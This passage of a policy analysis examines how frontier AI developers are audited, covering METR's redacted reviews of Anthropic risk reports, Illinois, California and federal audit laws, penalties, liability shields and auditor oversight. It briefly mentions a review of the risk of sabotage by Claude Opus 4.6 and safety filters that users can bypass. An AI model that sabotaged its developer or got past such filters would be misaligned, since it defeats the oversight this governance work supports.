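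In its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR wrote that the company could redact any non-public information. This power was broader than EconoTimes suggested when it described it as covering "certain sensitive findings". METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

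METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on them. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can tell from such a table which conclusions they have to take on trust, though they can't use it to check METR's reasoning.

METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

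In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) describes a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but only someone who had read both versions could have pointed out that it omitted how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was.

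OpenAI's four outside assessors can also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. An assessor can presumably refuse to delay, though one that hopes for a longer project next year has a reason to agree. Delay reduces the usefulness of findings about a particular model the most. If an assessor reports a weak safeguard in March and publishes in September, customers may have used the model for most of its commercial life before they learn of the problem.

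Public reports from statutory audits will probably resemble what METR was able to publish. Much of what Anthropic removed might qualify as trade secrets under the Illinois Act or the federal bill, so readers could again get a clear conclusion and little of the evidence. The main difference would be that a government official could read the rest under the federal bill.

### Should audit reports be public?

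Publishing an audit lets other experts find the auditor's mistakes, lets buyers compare companies, and can push companies to improve. In 2018 researchers published the error rates of face-analysis software from three named companies. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the products later that year, all three companies had greatly reduced their errors on darker-skinned women. Two companies not named in the first study did much worse on the same test. Five companies are too few to rule out other explanations for the improvement, and a company can improve the one result that a study publishes while neglecting everything else.

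The best argument for secrecy is that some details are dangerous, such as a working method for getting past a biological filter. Trade secrets also deserve protection, partly because developers will resist giving auditors deep access if they expect competitors to read the results. But neither argument justifies hiding that a company failed a test, since the company can usually disclose the failure without revealing the technique that caused it.

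Fear of litigation is harder to assess. Cooley warns developers that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. The public benefits when a report helps a regulator find violations. But staff may tell the auditor less if they expect to see their words in court, and the company may press for vaguer findings. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the legal duty begins. A company could use this private rehearsal to fix its problems early, or to learn which questions to prepare for.

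US aviation law offers a compromise. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its conclusions about the causes of accidents, but nobody can use those conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages. Courts can still admit the facts that investigators collected. A similar rule for AI audits would keep the auditor's opinion out of such suits while still letting injured people use the company's own records.

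#### Full reports for regulators

The most obvious compromise is to give regulators the full report and the public a redacted one, and Illinois could do this by restoring the clause it dropped. The Act already exempts unredacted copies from public records requests, so the main remaining risks are leaks and theft, which an agency could reduce by reading the report on the developer's premises.

The public would then depend on the regulator to act, as it does with US bank examiners, whose findings are confidential. According to the Federal Reserve's review, Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. Its depositors could not have known about these warnings. A regulator that receives full AI audit reports should at least have to publish how many serious findings each developer has left open, and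 for how long.

#### A check on redactions by the auditor

The auditor has read the original, so it can judge whether the redactions mislead. For example, METR (2026) compared the unredacted and public versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model. It assessed, among other things, the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of another report that included five passages missing from the public one.

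A law could require every auditor to add a short statement to the public copy on whether the redactions change a reader's impression of the report. This would take little work and reveal no secrets. An auditor who hopes for another contract may be too generous to the company, but an official with the full report could catch a false statement.

#### Standard summaries

A one-page form with fixed headings would make it harder for a developer to leave out the scope or hide a serious finding. It could list the systems examined, the period covered, the assurance level, the number of findings by severity and the requests the developer refused. Readers could then compare developers without reading long reports in different formats.

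However, simple counts of problems would mislead. Suppose one developer pays for a six-month audit that finds nine problems, and another pays for a three-week audit that finds two. The second developer would look better on the form, although its auditor may have missed most of its problems. Unless the form showed the assurance level beside the count, developers would have a reason to buy shallower audits.

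#### Delayed release

Security researchers often give a company a fixed time, commonly 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish the details. The same approach would suit an audit finding about a filter that users can bypass. The auditor could disclose the problem and its severity immediately, and publish the technical details after the repair. The deadline should be automatic, with extensions only where publication would still help attackers. Otherwise, a company could keep a finding secret indefinitely by renewing the delay.

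A law could also require developers to justify each trade-secret redaction again after three years or remove it, since a training method that was valuable in 2028 may be common knowledge by 2031. But instructions that would help someone make a biological weapon should stay secret permanently.

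## What happens when an audit finds a failure?

Suppose Alder, the invented developer from the two sample reports, promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model for its ability to help make a virus. In early 2029 the biologists fall behind schedule, and a manager releases a model on 1 March without waiting for them. The yearly auditor notices from the release records that the test is missing and delivers a final report on 1 October, when nobody yet knows whether the model is dangerous.

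### The skipped test under Illinois law

Alder learns of the finding first. By 31 October it must publish a summary and a redacted report, and send the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. By then customers have used the untested model for eight months. The 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents doesn't apply, because a missed test doesn't count as one.

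The auditor must describe the deviation and Alder's reasons for it, and may recommend better procedures. The Act, as the Illinois General Assembly passed it, doesn't require Alder to respond by fixing the deviation, adopting or answering the recommendations, or telling anyone whether it has since run the test. Alder still has a general duty to comply with its framework, but it can avoid that duty for future models by deleting the promise from the framework and publishing a justification within 30 days.

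The attorney general can sue Alder for breaking its framework. The penalty depends on how severe the violation is and can't exceed $1 million for a first violation. If Alder's release documents also claimed that the biologists had done the test, that false statement could count as a subsequent violation, with a limit of $3 million. New York's frontier law has the same limits, and California's limit is $1 million, according to Latham & Watkins.

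A fine of this size may be cheaper than obeying. If skipping the test let Alder release the model three weeks early and earn an extra $60 million, it would still be $59 million ahead after paying the maximum fine for a first violation.

The model can stay on sale throughout, because the Act gives no official the power to withdraw it over an audit finding. The Act forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement, which lists details such as owners and office addresses, but a developer that fails its audit can still renew this statement. The Act also leaves other legal remedies in place, so if Alder had advertised that it tests every model, the attorney general could try to use the state's consumer fraud law.

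### The same finding under the federal bill

The federal yearly audit has the same 30-day deadline, but the penalties are heavier. Under the U.S. House bill, Alder could pay up to $1 million for each violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. Alder would argue that it broke its promise once, on the day of the release, while the government would argue that the violation continues until somebody runs the test. On the government's reading, the maximum penalty would be $214 million by the day the auditor reports.

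A court could also order Alder to comply with its framework, which would include running the test. If the result was bad, the court could order a new safeguard only if the framework promised one. As in Illinois, Alder would not have to act on the auditor's recommendations.

State attorneys general who opted in could bring the same case, although a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause theirs. If the bill overrode the Illinois audit, the state could therefore enforce a federal audit that carries larger fines than its own.

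If Alder is a very large developer, it also has an IVO. Suppose the IVO reports on 1 October that the missing test leaves a serious weakness in Alder's control of biological risk, and recommends running the test and restricting the model in the meantime.

1. On 1 October, Alder and the Under Secretary receive the report at the same time.
2. By 15 October, Alder must tell the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, to carry out the recommendations.
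3. Within seven days of receiving that answer, the IVO must give Alder a signed opinion on whether these actions are adequate.
4. By 31 October, Alder must send the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion. It must also publish a redacted copy of the original report.

The public would learn about the weakness but might never learn whether the repair was adequate, because the bill doesn't require Alder to publish its plan or the IVO's opinion of it.

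These steps also don't oblige Alder to make the repair. The bill would fine a developer for failing to describe its corrective action or for misrepresenting it, but doesn't list failing to carry it out as an offence. Alder might therefore be safer openly refusing to run the test than promising to run it and doing nothing. If the IVO found that a promise was no longer accurate, it would have to file a supplemental report within seven days. Alder would then have seven days to answer, and the Under Secretary would have to receive Alder's response and a new opinion from the IVO within 21 days of the supplemental report. The Under Secretary could also order a separate assessment to check on the repair.

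The regulations could close this gap. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", though it doesn't clearly attach a fine to breaking them. It might be safer to add to the minimum requirements for frameworks a promise to carry out an IVO's recommendations by a set date. A developer that ignored the recommendations would then be breaking its own framework, which the bill already punishes with daily fines. The developer would need a way to appeal to the Under Secretary, since an IVO can recommend something useless or harmful.

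### When could the government stop a model?

Under the bill, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could also act without a referral and against any frontier developer, including one too small to need an audit.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too immediate. The developer could apply for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the application. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need written findings and could last 90 days, renewable for up to 90 days at a time if new findings supported it. The developer could challenge a final order in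 court, but the order would normally stay in force during the case. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The skipped test might justify such an order, depending on how "imminent" is read. In the ordinary sense of the word it probably would not, because a missing result is not evidence of an approaching disaster. But the bill defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Read literally, the risk has to be present but the disaster doesn't have to be near. A Secretary could argue that a capable model on sale without a biological test already poses a material risk. A developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless. The difference matters because the bill has no weaker power to halt a model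 that an IVO finds inadequate but not imminently dangerous.

A different approach is to require approval before release. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a federal framework that would make developers submit to an evaluation by CAISI, the government's AI-testing centre, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute pointed out that the agency's capacity to keep up limits how effective such a requirement can be. Removing the deadline would solve that problem but let an understaffed agency delay safe models indefinitely.

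#### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's objection

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for broader government powers. In a June essay quoted in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of SB 813, he compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set the threshold at a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", while warning against overly broad powers. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that the government also have the power to block risky training.

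Stopping training could prevent harm that stopping a release cannot, because intruders can steal a finished model before anyone sells it, and the developer can use it internally to build a more dangerous one. But until the model exists, an auditor has less evidence to judge it by, mainly how earlier models behaved and the developer's security and plans for detecting trouble. A mistaken halt would also be expensive. If idle computers and lost time cost a developer $8 million a day, a 45-day halt would cost $360 million.

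David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. He meant that an industry had gained control of the rules meant to restrain it, which is often done to keep competitors out. In October, Sacks had made a more specific complaint about a bill written by Anthropic. He thought some of its ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies but feared it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The bill set its threshold at 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also described a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

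The October complaint has some merit. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more companies each year, and Anthropic already has evaluators on site while a smaller competitor would have to start from nothing. But these are reasons to raise the threshold and keep it updated, which the FRONTIER Act would allow the Under Secretary to do. They don't show that the government can do without the power to stop dangerous training. Amodei's plan would also require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model is used to help build the next one, which would restrict Anthropic as much as any other company.

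An official could also use the power to favour one company over another. Written findings, a hearing and court review would make this harder, so any broader power should keep them.

### Penalties short of a halt

Most audit failures will not justify stopping a model. Other consequences work through different people, and some of them need no new law.

| Consequence | Who imposes it | Where it works best | Main weakness |
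|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Customers, staff and journalists | Buyers can easily switch to another supplier | Few people may read or understand a redacted report |
| Deadline for repair | A regulator or certification firm | The fault has a known remedy | Does little without a penalty for missing it |
| Fine | A court or regulator | The fine exceeds what the company gained | A small fine becomes a business cost |
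| Loss of a certificate | The certification firm | Important customers insist on the certificate | The firm may lose a paying client |
| Exclusion from government purchasing | Public agencies | The government is a large customer with other suppliers | Agencies may lose a tool they need |
| Higher insurance costs | Insurers | Losses are frequent and moderate in size | Policy limits leave the largest disasters out |

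A certification firm that finds a serious fault normally gives the company time to correct it. If the fault remains, the firm suspends the certificate, usually for no more than six months, before withdrawing it. This gives the company a continuing reason to fix the fault, whereas a single fine gives it none once paid. But the certificate may cover only the company's procedures, so Alder could get it back by adopting a better release form, without ever testing the model it had already sold.

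US agencies can bar an irresponsible contractor from new federal contracts, generally for up to three years. This could be worse than any fine in the Illinois law for a company that sells mainly to the government, but it would hardly affect a developer whose customers are consumers. Agencies would also hesitate to bar a frontier developer because there are only a handful. A narrower ban on buying the affected model until the developer corrects the problem would be more credible.

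An insurer can respond to a failed audit faster than a court can. If an audit led an insurer to raise its estimate of a company's yearly claims from $2 million to $4 million, the premium would probably rise by at least $2 million, twice the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois. The company could avoid the increase by fixing the fault before renewal. It could also hide the report or find an insurer that asks fewer questions, so the incentive works better if the policy requires the company to hand over every audit.

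Anthropic's June framework would tie civil penalties to worldwide revenue and raise them for repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026). A fine of 1% would be $200 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue and $5 million for one with $500 million. A percentage treats companies of different sizes more equally than a fixed limit does, but a trivial lapse at a huge company shouldn't cost $200 million, so a court or regulator would still have to adjust the percentage for the seriousness of the breach and the money the company saved by it.

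### What is an audit worth in court?

An audit can also affect what a developer owes people it has harmed. The Illinois Act doesn't let them sue for a violation of the Act, but it preserves their rights under other laws, such as negligence law. They could try to use the audit report to show that the developer knew about a problem and didn't fix it.

An audit finding is strong evidence against a developer only if it relates to the harm that occurred. If Alder's model helped someone make a virus in December, the October report would be powerful evidence, because Alder had known for two months that nobody had done the biological test. If attackers used the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the same finding would prove little, since the missing test had nothing to do with hacking.

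US courts generally don't allow a plaintiff to use repairs made after an injury as proof of earlier carelessness, so companies have less reason to fear, as they sometimes do, that a repair will look like an admission of guilt. But the rule doesn't usually exclude an audit report written before the injury.

#### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

California considered giving developers much more protection. Suppose an outside body certifies Alder's coding agent after its assessors miss a weak safeguard. Attackers then use the agent to disable hospital equipment, and an injured patient sues Alder for negligence.

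- Under the first version of SB 813, which made certification a defence, the patient would probably have lost, even with good evidence that Alder had been careless.
- Under a later version, Alder would have had only the rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. This was a smaller advantage than it sounds, because someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway. It would mainly have helped Alder in close cases.
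- By June 2026 the shield had apparently gone. The committee's summary of that version mentions liability only to note that failure to meet one of the new standards would not by itself make a company liable. The bill had the support of AI safety groups, while technology trade associations opposed it.
- Under the enacted text on GovBuddy, an audit performed under an identified standard is evidence but doesn't decide the case. Alder could show the jury its audit, and the patient could show that the auditor had spent only a day on the safeguard that failed.

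The final wording refers to the fact that an audit took place, not to a favourable result, so a plaintiff can presumably rely on it too. It also doesn't require the auditor to be an IVO. Courts would probably have admitted much of this evidence without the new law, since they already treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of reasonable care, but seldom as proof.

#### Should a good audit protect the developer?

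The main argument for legal protection is that it gives companies a reason to buy audits that no law requires. Suppose an audit and the repairs it prompts cost $10 million, and the company faces a 4% chance of a $500 million judgment, an expected loss of $20 million. A complete defence would save the company that $20 million, which is more than the audit and repairs cost. If the audit only counted as evidence, and cut the chance of losing from 4% to 3.6%, it would save $2 million. The company might then skip the audit unless the repairs themselves prevented enough harm.

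Protection also offers certainty. No one can be sure what a jury in 2031 will consider reasonable care for an AI agent sold in 2028. A large developer can set money aside for that risk, but a small one may abandon a useful product. If the small developer knows that meeting a published standard is enough, it can plan. It may also be more candid with an auditor whose approval protects it than with one whose notes might appear in a lawsuit.

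A liability shield makes a lenient auditor more valuable. In the example, a favourable certificate would be worth $20 million to a company that usually chooses its own auditor. Competing auditors would face more pressure to approve weak safeguards, and injured people would bear the losses from the auditors' mistakes. If the auditor were also immune from lawsuits, as the FRONTIER Act proposes for IVOs, a victim could have nobody to sue. The bill would not, however, give developers immunity in return for a good assessment.

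A shield could also discourage developers from going beyond the standard. Suppose Alder's engineers discover a danger that the standard doesn't mention. The company has less reason to pay for a fix if the certificate protects it either way. This problem grows as the standard gets older and the model changes.

American law on medical devices suggests how much examination might justify protecting a developer from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk device blocked many state-law claims over its safety. Regulators spent an average of 1,200 hours on each such application. In 1996 the Court had refused similar protection to a device that went through a lighter review, which averaged about 20 hours. The decisions depended on what federal law required and not on the hours alone. Still, a three-week AI audit by a firm the developer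 chose looks more like the lighter review.

Some laws also offer partial protection from liability. Ohio gives businesses that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches. Connecticut protects such businesses only against punitive damages, so victims can still recover their losses. Connecticut's approach seems better for AI audits. A legislature could limit the protection to harms the auditor examined, and withdraw it if the developer concealed evidence or ignored a serious finding. A full defence would be hard to justify unless someone other than the developer assigned the auditor and the examination was much deeper than most are today.

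California's final rule is therefore sensible for a voluntary system whose standards don't yet exist, but few developers will undergo an audit for the legal benefit alone. If the state wants more audits, it would do better to require them than to encourage them by limiting victims' rights to compensation.

### When heavy penalties weaken the findings

Penalties that are too harsh can also make audits less effective. If a finding might cost Alder $214 million, Alder will argue over its wording. It may also make fewer promises in its next framework, route documents through its lawyers, or hire an audit firm known for reading "material" narrowly. Illinois auditors have to describe only material deviations, so an auditor who wanted to help Alder could call the missing test a scheduling problem and leave it out of the report.

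Honest auditors feel the pressure too. Financial auditors have to warn readers when they seriously doubt that a company can stay in business, but the warning can frighten lenders and help cause the company's collapse. An IVO that was 60% sure of an imminent catastrophic risk would face similar pressure, because its referral could halt a product that millions of people use.

Suppose 100 developers each commit the same breach. With a $1 million fine, auditors report 90 of the breaches, and the average penalty per breach is $900,000. With a $20 million fine, they report only 40, and the average penalty is $8 million. The larger fine still deters developers more, but the public never hears about 50 breaches that the smaller fine would have brought to light. For a new technology, where regulators are still learning what goes wrong, losing that information may do more harm than the smaller fine's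 weaker deterrence.

One way to reduce the conflict is to separate the finding from the penalty. The auditor would record that Alder promised a test and did not run it, and an official would decide what penalty, if any, to impose. This is easier when the law requires auditors to list every deviation, however small, and grade it on a fixed scale. The auditor could still choose too low a grade, but could not omit the deviation without making the report false.

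Another is to set a small penalty for the failure itself and a much larger one for not fixing it on time. Alder might pay a modest fine for skipping the test, then have 30 days to run it, during which it would have to restrict the model. A large daily fine would begin only if it missed the deadline. An auditor's report of the omission would then require the client to run the test, and could ruin the client only if it did nothing. This would be too lenient for a developer that skipped the test on purpose or had already caused serious harm, so the full penalty should remain available in those cases.

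The US Environmental Protection Agency goes further for companies that report themselves. Under its audit policy, a company that finds a violation through its own checks, discloses it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60 can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules. The policy excludes repeated violations, those that cause serious harm and those found through monitoring that the law already requires.

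A similar rule would give Alder a reason to look for the missing test itself, because it would lose the discount if it waited for the auditor. If its staff noticed the omission on 1 April, Alder could report it by 22 April and finish the test by the end of May, four months before the auditor's report.

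## Who oversees the auditors?

If an auditor in Illinois dismissed Alder's missing biological test as a scheduling problem, the mistake would probably go unnoticed. The state doesn't license AI auditors or inspect their work, and officials receive only a redacted report. An overseer's job is to find such mistakes and deal with the auditors who make them. The work has six parts:

- Admission. The overseer decides who may do audits, or who may use an official title.
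- Standards. It defines what a proper audit involves, so that an auditor accused of careless work can't simply reply that it used a different method. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made inspectors more consistent.
- Inspection. It reads the files behind a finished audit and checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. This can expose careless work that nobody has complained about.
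- Investigation. It follows up complaints, which requires the power to demand documents.
- Punishment. It needs a range of penalties, or it will have to choose between ruining an auditor and doing nothing.
- Publication. It tells clients and readers which auditors do bad work.

### From peer review to a public board

American accountants once did most of the work of overseeing auditors themselves. From the late 1970s, firms that audited public companies reviewed each other's work in a programme run by their professional institute, the AICPA. The profession also funded the board that oversaw the programme. A firm that harshly criticised a competitor could expect another competitor to review its own work soon. In 2001 Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen, another of the five largest firms, and gave it a clean report.

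Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that hid debts, inflated its profits and went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. According to Raji and colleagues, many people believe that Andersen's fear of losing this business contributed to accounting that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

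Later in June 2002 WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted to billions of dollars in false accounting. The next month Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's five members, only two of whom may be, or have been, certified public accountants.

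### How the accounting board works

Any firm that audits a US public company must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes the auditing standards, subject to the SEC's approval. Its inspectors visit firms that audit more than 100 public companies every year and the others at least every three years. They pick some of each firm's audits, mostly ones that look risky, then read the files and question the staff. The board can fine firms and individuals or bar them from auditing public companies. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million, its largest penalty at the time, because hundreds of staff had cheated on training exams.

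Public companies provide most of the board's money through a compulsory fee that rises with their market value. Brokers and dealers also contribute. The 2025 budget was about $400 million. Choosing a lenient auditor doesn't lower a company's fee, and audit firms can't threaten to switch inspectors.

In 2024 the board's inspectors found that in 39% of the audits they reviewed, the audit firm had too little evidence for its opinion, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. The companies' accounts weren't necessarily wrong, and these rates probably overstate the problem across all audits because inspectors look for risky ones. Still, the rates suggest that inadequate audits remain common two decades after the board's creation.

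#### Did inspection improve audits?

Two studies that Raji and colleagues cite suggest that it did. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the 2002 law, and that they tended to be worse than the firms that stayed. Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States and compared those in countries that admitted the PCAOB's inspectors with those in countries that kept them out. The auditors open to inspection did better work. For example, they were more likely to warn that a client might fail.

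Neither study was a randomised experiment. Inspections began at the same time as many other new rules, and countries that admit foreign inspectors may have better auditors anyway. But both results fit the Gujarat experiment, where auditors became more truthful once they knew someone might repeat their measurements.

#### The board's own weaknesses

The PCAOB doesn't publish its criticisms of a firm's quality controls if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives firms a good reason to fix them, but in the meantime clients may hire a firm without knowing about its problems. Disciplinary cases also stay confidential, normally until they end, which can take years.

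The board has also had trouble with staff who move to the firms they inspect. KPMG hired former PCAOB employees and obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine, so its staff could review those files beforehand. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle charges that included this scheme. An AI overseer would recruit from an even smaller pool of candidates and face the same risk.

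The board is politically vulnerable. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its duties to the SEC, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision didn't belong in a budget bill. The SEC's chairman pushed out the board's chair that July, and the SEC later replaced most of the members. Even a separate body with its own income can lose its independence if the officials who oversee it choose its members and approve its budget.

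### The case for an AI audit board

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues compared 13 US audit programmes in fields including company accounts, organic food, medical devices and nursing homes. Nearly all had specific standards, and all gave auditors some access to confidential information, but only a minority required auditors to rotate. Public agencies that carried out inspections couldn't inspect everyone, so they often chose their targets from complaints or signs of risk.

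The programmes differed so much that the word "audit" revealed little about how strict they were. Raji and colleagues argue that an audit may be "functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit" if the company picks and pays the auditor, controls the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards.

One recommendation is an audit oversight board for AI, either inside a public agency or as a separate public-interest institution. The board would monitor auditors, set the scope and standards of their work, and discipline those who broke the rules. It could also set rules on auditor rotation and on whether auditors may sell other services to the companies they audit. It might vet auditors too, because companies often refuse access by arguing that they can't trust outsiders with their secrets.

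Raji and colleagues are less keen on government licensing. Stricter licensing of dentists brought no measurable gain in quality on average, nor did the extra education that states required of accountants, and studies of teachers gave mixed results. Raji and colleagues therefore prefer accreditation through a professional organisation, along with public oversight. On this evidence, a government with a limited budget should probably spend more of it on checking auditors' work than on testing auditors before they may practise.

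The PCAOB's success may not carry over to AI. Its inspectors started with auditing standards that accountants had developed over decades, but an AI board would have to write standards while inspecting auditors against them. If the standards were too detailed, auditors might tick boxes instead of thinking, a danger Raji and colleagues also note. But inspections would help the board improve its standards. If inspectors found that three auditors had missed the same kind of hidden filter, the board could require every auditor to look for one.

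### What overseers could do under the 2026 texts

| Task | PCAOB, for financial auditors | California's Government Operations Agency, for registered AI auditors | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, for IVOs (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Registration | Registration | Licence |
| Standards | Writes them | May adopt professional standards | Sets minimum requirements for assessments |
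| Inspection | Every one to three years | Not mentioned | Not routine, but can order a repeat assessment |
| Investigation | Can demand documents and testimony | After a complaint | Can read the full report and supporting materials |
| Punishment | Fines, suspensions and bans | Removal from the registry; referral to the Attorney General | Loss of the licence |
| Publication | Inspection reports, with some criticisms withheld | Registration details | No duty to publish an IVO's record |

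#### California relies on complaints

The enacted text of AB 1405, published by CalMatters, requires the agency to open a website where people can report misconduct by a registered auditor. The agency may investigate when it receives a report. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. It must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to correct the problem or contest the removal.

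The people best placed to recognise a bad audit may have little reason to report it. Only the audited company is sure to receive the report, and it is unlikely to complain if the auditor missed a serious fault. A company with a strict auditor has more reason to complain, so complaints could fall mainly on auditors who do their job. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which complaints about nursing homes predicted their later inspection results. But job applicants can't see a bad audit the way residents and their families can see bad care.

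The auditor's own staff may be the best source of information about violations. The law forbids a registered auditor to stop employees from reporting suspected violations to the agency, the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or to punish them for doing so. A junior analyst whose manager deleted a finding could therefore, at least in theory, report the deletion safely.

AB 1405 gives the agency no power to fine auditors or suspend them for a fixed time, and it sets no waiting period before a removed auditor can register again. The Attorney General could try to use California's general law on unfair business practices, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, but a penalty of that size would do little to deter a firm that charges $1 million for an audit.

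Different rules apply to accountants. If the agency determines that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The board can revoke an accountant's licence, a much heavier penalty than removal from the AI registry, but its investigators know more about accounting than about language models. The text also seems to exclude accountants from the agency's ordinary power to investigate, even though the agency must find a violation before involving the board. Regulations should clarify who gathers the evidence for that finding.

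#### Suspending an IVO in California

SB 813 gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. According to the enacted text on GovBuddy, these procedures must account for failures to follow standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence. The list doesn't include whether the systems an IVO assessed turned out to be safe.

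An IVO that lost its designation could still do the same work, because assessors don't need the designation to do it. It could also stay on the AB 1405 registry unless the agency removed it separately. Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods, governance and funding, but it doesn't have to list its audits or any faults it later finds it missed.

BSA, a software trade association, complained that SB 813 contains few objective minimum qualifications for IVOs. Vague criteria also make discipline harder, because an agency that uses them to admit assessors will struggle to prove that an assessor no longer qualifies.

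The standards commission that legislators dropped from SB 813 was closer to the board that Raji and colleagues recommend. Its members would have served four-year terms and included the Attorney General, the president of the Board of Accountancy and a representative of workers, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law has only working groups that advise the agency.

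#### What would oversight cost?

The only official cost estimate is for an earlier version of AB 1405, which the agency expected to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). That estimate covered the website, staff, data management and handling complaints, but not routine inspections of audits, because the bill didn't require any. The final law covers more audits and adds a removal procedure, so it may cost more.

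If annual fees covered the whole estimate, each auditor would pay $50,000 to $100,000 if 100 registered, or $5,000 to $10,000 if 1,000 did. The higher fees would drive out many small firms, so the state may have to pay part of the cost from general taxes, at least at first. A fee that rose with an auditor's revenue would also help.

The Board of Accountancy warned in 2025 that overlapping responsibilities could add to these costs. The state's Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechCA argued that it was too early to require audits before standards, qualified auditors and clear oversight existed. The final laws don't require companies to have audits, which answers part of the objection. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the software association also feared separate rules in California while national and international standards were still developing,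 but OpenAI supported both laws.

### The proposed federal overseer

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Under Secretary would know much more about the auditors' work than California's agency would. They would receive each IVO's unredacted report and could ask for the materials behind it. They could also order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This comes close to a PCAOB inspection, and it could reveal more if a second IVO repeated the tests instead of only reading the files. But the bill doesn't require any such checks or say that a different IVO must do them.

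These powers cover only IVOs. The bill creates no overseer for the auditors who would do large developers' yearly compliance audits. The Attorney General could sue a developer for hiring an incompetent auditor, but no one could stop that auditor from working for another developer.

Even for IVOs, the bill provides few penalties between a warning and the loss of a licence. It forbids an IVO to knowingly misrepresent or omit anything material in a report, but its fines apply only to developers. The Under Secretary could withdraw the IVO's licence, and prosecutors might use the general federal law against false statements to the government. The bill doesn't mention temporary suspensions, although the Under Secretary could write rules on corrective action.

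An overseer whose only penalty is severe may hesitate to use it, especially when there are few auditors. In 2005 the Justice Department chose not to prosecute KPMG over illegal tax shelters after the firm admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay $456 million. Many observers thought prosecutors feared reducing the four remaining large accounting firms to three. If only three IVOs existed and one did poor work, the Under Secretary would face a similar choice. A six-month ban on new clients, or a fine large enough to wipe out the profit on the bad assessment, would be easier to impose.

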